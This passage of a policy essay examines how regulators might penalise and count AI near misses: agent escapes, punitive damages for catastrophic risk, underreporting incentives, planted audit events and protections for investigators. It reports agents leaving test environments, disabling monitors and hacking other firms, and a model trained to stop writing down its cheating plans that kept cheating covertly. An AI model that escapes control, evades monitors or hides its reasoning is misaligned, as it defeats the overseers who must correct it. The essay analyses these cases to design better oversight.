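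California can use OpenAI's incidents in a similar way, but only those before the July attack could show what the company knew beforehand. Later incidents could still support an order to change the company's current practices. The complaint's introduction gives no dates for the 80 incidents, so the strongest evidence of notice is the series of warnings before the attack. OpenAI has admitted that some of those warnings should have led to a faster response.

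The 80 incidents would be poor evidence that a catastrophe was likely. If none of 80 independent and equally dangerous incidents ended in catastrophe, the chance per incident could still be as high as about 3.7%, but it could also be one in a billion. The incidents can still be strong proof that OpenAI needed better controls, even though they barely help estimate the risk of catastrophe.

### Weil's proposal to charge for the catastrophe that did not happen

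Ordinary damages cover only the harm that occurred. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this gives AI developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A company that caused a large enough catastrophe could not pay for it, no insurer would cover the full loss, and there might be no working court to hear the case. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of uninsurable catastrophe.

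In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. The injured patients could sue for their own losses. But the system's behaviour would also suggest that the developer had released a system it could not control, and that one with more ambitious goals might have done far worse.

A hypothetical developer sells an agent that buys supplies for other companies. Each year there is a 50% chance that the agent will break into a supplier's computers and do $2 million of damage, leading to a successful lawsuit. The same weakness in the agent also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

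- Expected catastrophic harm: $1 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $10 million a year.
- Expected successful lawsuits: 0.5 a year.
- Punitive damages needed per lawsuit: $10 million ÷ 0.5 = $20 million.

Suppose the developer could remove the weakness for $5 million a year. With ordinary damages alone, it expects to pay 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million a year, so leaving the weakness in place is cheaper. With punitive damages, it expects to pay 0.5 × $22 million = $11 million a year, so it has a reason to remove the weakness.

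This works only if the modest harm and the catastrophe have a common cause. Weil would make the award depend on how far precautions against the modest harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a court would have to decide whether the common-cause hypothesis was true for the failure in each case.

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. In the example, a hundredfold disagreement between expert witnesses would produce a hundredfold difference in the award:

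| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected catastrophic harm | Punitive award | Ratio to the $2 million of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $2 million | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $20 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $200 million | 100 to 1 |

Weil's side can reply that ignoring the catastrophe amounts to an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. That is a fair point about incentives, but a less persuasive reason to make one defendant pay $200 million when another jury, hearing a different expert, might have chosen $2 million.

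Existing law also creates obstacles. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and many other states have similar rules. Weil wants to drop such requirements for these cases, which would mean changing the law.

The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. *TXO* gives Weil only limited support, because the Court explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm it had considered was harm to the plaintiff. It also held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring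 people outside the case, which would include nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by making the developer pay the state instead, under a published formula. The payment would then be a civil penalty, subject to the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines. The formula would still need a probability of catastrophe. Weil's original scheme also would not cover a true near miss, because nobody would have an injury to sue over.

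### The heaviest rule the evidence supports

The GM cases suggest a rule that is stronger than a trigger for inspection but avoids the problems of a cap. The government sought penalties of up to $400,000 in each case because GM had disobeyed an order to warn owners, not because its parts had broken. An AI law could likewise penalise a developer for failing to respond to a first escape, but not for the escape itself.

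After any of a short list of observable events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or disabling a monitor, the developer would have to stop the activity, keep the records and tell the regulator. The developer could restart only after showing that it had fixed the problem. The regulator could inspect the fix and order a longer pause. It would only have to show that a barrier had failed and that the developer had carried on, without needing to know how often such events lead to catastrophe.

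This rule would have applied to OpenAI, regardless of what the company's own safety framework required, on 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. A cap on the number of escapes would need stronger evidence, ideally from an experiment showing that reducing minor failures also reduces severe ones.

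## What happens to a precursor measure once penalties attach to it?

Penalizing precursor events gives a company a reason to prevent them, but also a reason not to notice or report them. The company that must report an event is usually also the one that detects it, and leaving an event out of the records is often cheaper than preventing it. A rule without fines can have the same effect. If a developer must stop work whenever it reports that an agent has escaped, every report delays its work and costs it money.

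### How a count can fall without any gain in safety

The number of reports that reach a regulator depends on three things:

Reports = true events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose a developer has 40 escapes a year and the regulator hears about 90% of them. The regulator then starts fining developers for each escape, and the share it hears about falls to 40%.

| | True events | Share detected and reported | Reports |
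|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| After, with no change in safety | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| After, with twice as many escapes | 80 | 40% | 32 |

The count falls from 36 to 16, which looks like a 56% improvement, but the developer is no safer. Even if the true number of escapes doubled, the regulator would receive fewer reports than before the penalty.

The share could fall to 40% in two ways. The developer might detect 80% of its escapes and conceal half of those. Or it might report everything it detects but cut back its monitoring until it detects only 40%. The regulator receives 16 reports in both cases, but in the second the developer conceals nothing, so a law against concealment would not apply.

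### Evidence from workplace injuries

Researchers have studied this problem most closely among workers, who usually report an injury to the same employer that can punish them for it. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices at three training programmes. They asked how often people on each apprentice's current site reported injuries, and whether the employer disciplined or threatened workers who got hurt. Of the 70 apprentices whose employers did so, 24% said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with about 48% of the others.

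Unlike discipline, rewards were not associated with less reporting. Reporting was 23% more common where individual workers could win cash or prizes for avoiding injury, and 26% more common where whole crews could. However, one carpenter described crews hiding injuries to earn a bonus after 100 days. The survey cannot prove that discipline reduced reporting, because it recorded apprentices' impressions at a single time and employers who punish injured workers probably differ from others in many ways.

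Other evidence on bonuses is limited. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found only two studies of whether safety rewards affect injury reporting, and neither detected a relationship. But experts and industry officials told GAO that paying workers for low injury rates may discourage reporting. BP's Texas City refinery tied bonuses to low injury rates before the 2005 explosion, and an independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

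OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, runs programmes that exempt some employers with good safety systems from routine inspections. It bars employers from these programmes if they reward workers for low injury rates. But GAO explains that an employer in the main programme must have had a reported injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the last three years. OSHA therefore gives employers much the same incentive that it forbids them to give their workers.

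Many events would go unreported even without penalties, because fear of punishment is only one reason workers don't report them. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The highest figure is for nursing-home workers with back pain who did not claim compensation, while the range for reports to managers was 20% to 74%. Workers said they feared the consequences, but also that reporting took too much effort or that the injury was not serious.

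An unusually low ratio of less serious injuries to major ones is a reason to check for missing reports, because major injuries are harder to hide. In April 2010 Britain's rail regulator questioned the low number of lost-time injuries that Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, was reporting relative to major injuries. The ratio can also change for reasons other than underreporting, as the research on Heinrich's triangle found.

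The industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that the company had failed to declare 500 to 600 accidents between 2005 and 2010, according to SHP, a safety magazine. RailUK puts the under-reporting rate at 37% to 42%. Some people had misunderstood the rules, but most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Staff and contractors feared reprisals, and contractors thought they would get less work if they reported an injury. The board found no evidence of a link to directors' bonuses, but it did find an "indirect linkage" to how the company assessed bonuses for individuals.

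### When companies must report to an authority

Protection from punishment can also greatly increase reporting in transport. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential, protected those who filed them, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports probably concerned minor events, so the increase does not measure how many serious events controllers had previously left unreported.

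Wei and Heim cite medical research which found that when the law required hospitals to pass on reports with names attached, fear of being identified deterred staff from using even their hospital's internal reporting system. They also cite evidence that a lack of confidentiality changes which kinds of events people report, so a regulator can't correct for the missing reports by scaling up the total.

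Mandatory reporting to an authority that can punish sometimes works. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

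Those researchers could judge the laws by complaints from victims, who may complain even if the company reports nothing. A near miss has no victim, and often nobody outside the company knows it happened, so a regulator usually has no such check.

### Why the problem is worse for AI

When an AI agent escapes from a test, the only complete record may be on the developer's own computers. Sidhu and colleagues found that regulations and standards generally make the companies that build or deploy AI responsible for monitoring it. Their records depend on what they set their monitors to detect. A developer can reduce the number of incidents it records by raising the threshold for an alert, and it may be able to justify this because staff have to check each alert and too many false alarms can overwhelm them.

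Outsiders may notice an attack without knowing whose agent carried it out. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. GovAI therefore recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without them, a developer that does not notice or report an attack by its agent may escape detection, even when the attack has harmed another company.

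A developer can also train a model to stop the behaviour the regulator counts. This makes the model safer only if the training removes the cause of the behaviour, and chat-based training failed to do that in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they had penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without writing down the plan. Carpenters who hide injuries do so knowingly, but a developer could train a model to conceal its plans without meaning to.

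### Penalties for hiding an event

The simplest remedy is to penalise concealment instead of the event, as federal authorities did with Cruise and as Danish law does with air traffic controllers. The expected penalty then has to exceed what a company saves by staying silent. If news of an escape would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and concealment had a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

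Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty to $40 million. This may be more realistic than a $200 million fine, but someone would have to check the company's records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that independent auditors could help detect misreporting and proposes sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. If sanctions covered only deliberate misreporting, a developer could avoid them by not looking for reportable events.

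### Separating lessons from blame

Regulators can also use separate channels to collect information for learning and for enforcement. In aviation, NASA receives near-miss reports because it has no power to punish pilots. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad, which is another reason to use an outside agency. Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, argues for an AI near-miss reporting system modelled on aviation's, with voluntary, confidential reports and no punishment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would combine voluntary reports with mandatory ones and reports from the public.

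A voluntary system is no use if companies stay out of it. The US railway regulator set up a confidential scheme run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have no equivalent of the unions that help run airline programmes.

Some AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement.

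US law separates learning from blame in a different way after an accident. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The board can therefore publish its view of the probable cause without deciding who has to pay. Litigants can still use investigators' factual reports under the board's regulations, demand an airline's records and hire their own experts.

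This model may suit AI better than anonymous reporting, which is hard to achieve when there are so few frontier developers. An investigator could name the company and publish a full account. A statute would bar the investigator's conclusions from damages suits but leave the transcripts available to both sides.

The bar would leave victims to pay for their own analysis of what went wrong. It might also do little to reassure a developer that is more worried about being sued by the government. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and court orders instead of damages for victims, so a rule worded like the NTSB's might not apply to it. It is also hard to measure how much more candid the bar makes witnesses, because it has applied throughout the board's history.

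### Safe harbours for prompt reports

The safe harbours that GovAI wants to test would go further by waiving some penalties for prompt and full reports. IAPS suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system.

The protection needs limits, as it has for US pilots, or a developer could gain immunity by reporting everything. An AI law could waive the fine for an escape reported within 72 hours, but still penalise the developer for ignoring earlier warnings or failing to fix the problem. It could also leave anyone harmed free to sue.

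With those limits, the offer might not be worth much to developers. Current AI laws impose almost no penalties for near misses, so there is little to waive. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably deter developers more. Protection from lawsuits would be a stronger incentive, but it would leave victims to cover their own losses.

### Automatic records and planted events

Automatic records can capture events that people do not report, as radar did around Reagan National. AI agents can leave even more detailed records, but they are useful only if the developer keeps them and somebody searches them. GovAI wants the law to require developers to keep them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' existing memory systems may not be good enough for tracing an incident, and that keeping users' data raises privacy concerns.

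Even with automatic records, someone must still decide what counts as an event. A developer that can no longer omit an escape from its reports may instead classify it as a harmless software error. A regulator could check for this by having outside reviewers independently classify a random sample of the records.

An auditor can plant events to estimate how many a developer misses. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice. Without telling the monitoring team, an auditor could instruct an AI agent to make a harmless attempt to leave its test environment.

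Suppose that after the penalty in the earlier example, the auditor plants 50 events in the developer's systems, and 20 of them appear in the developer's reports. The developer is detecting and reporting about 40% of events. Since the regulator also received 16 reports of real escapes, the true number is about 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40, and the apparent improvement disappears. With only 50 planted events, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 58. Planting 200 events and getting the same 40% result would narrow the range to about 34 to 48.

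Those ranges allow for chance in how many planted events the developer catches, but they assume that real escapes are as easy to detect as planted ones. An agent that is trying to hide would be harder to catch, so the true number of escapes could be higher. Monitors that are AI models might also recognise the planted events as tests. Even with these weaknesses, a developer that stops looking for events will do as badly under this method as one that looks but doesn't report what it finds.

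### Who investigates, and who may talk to them

Someone outside the company still has to find out why the worst events happened. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. CSET proposes an independent agency for significant AI incidents. An agency with legal power to demand records would not need a company's invitation, whereas METR had to agree with OpenAI on the scope of its work.

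Investigators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of violations but gave no details, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

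The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI verbally gave Korbak's way of communicating with METR as the reason for the dismissal. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. Wang says the company's IT staff had been asked to remove this access but failed to do so. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and says senior staff supported this work. All three fear that their dismissals will discourage colleagues from raising concerns, and want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

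OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts. Employees who help investigators need to know exactly what they may share if OpenAI's account is right, and they can lose their jobs for helping if the researchers are right. In either case, a written agreement made before an investigation begins would help, because it could list what staff may disclose and protect those who keep to it. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic dangers, but does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people they may safely tell.

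### Confidentiality and public accountability

Some of these remedies conflict. People report more freely when their reports are confidential, but the public can't tell whether anyone acted on them. Publishing everything would put more pressure on regulators and developers but also make candour riskier. California's lawsuit, for example, cites OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents.

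Developers would also have a reason to keep fewer automatic records if regulators could use every AI transcript to impose fines, without limits like those on the use of pilots' flight data.

A regulator can reduce the conflict by publishing some information and keeping some confidential. It could keep confidential the names of employees who report problems and any security flaws the developer has not yet fixed. It could publish each developer's number of serious events, the amount of agent use, and whether the developer has made the promised repairs. It could also publish the share of planted events the developer caught, so that a developer that monitored less would have a lower event count but also a visibly worse detection rate.
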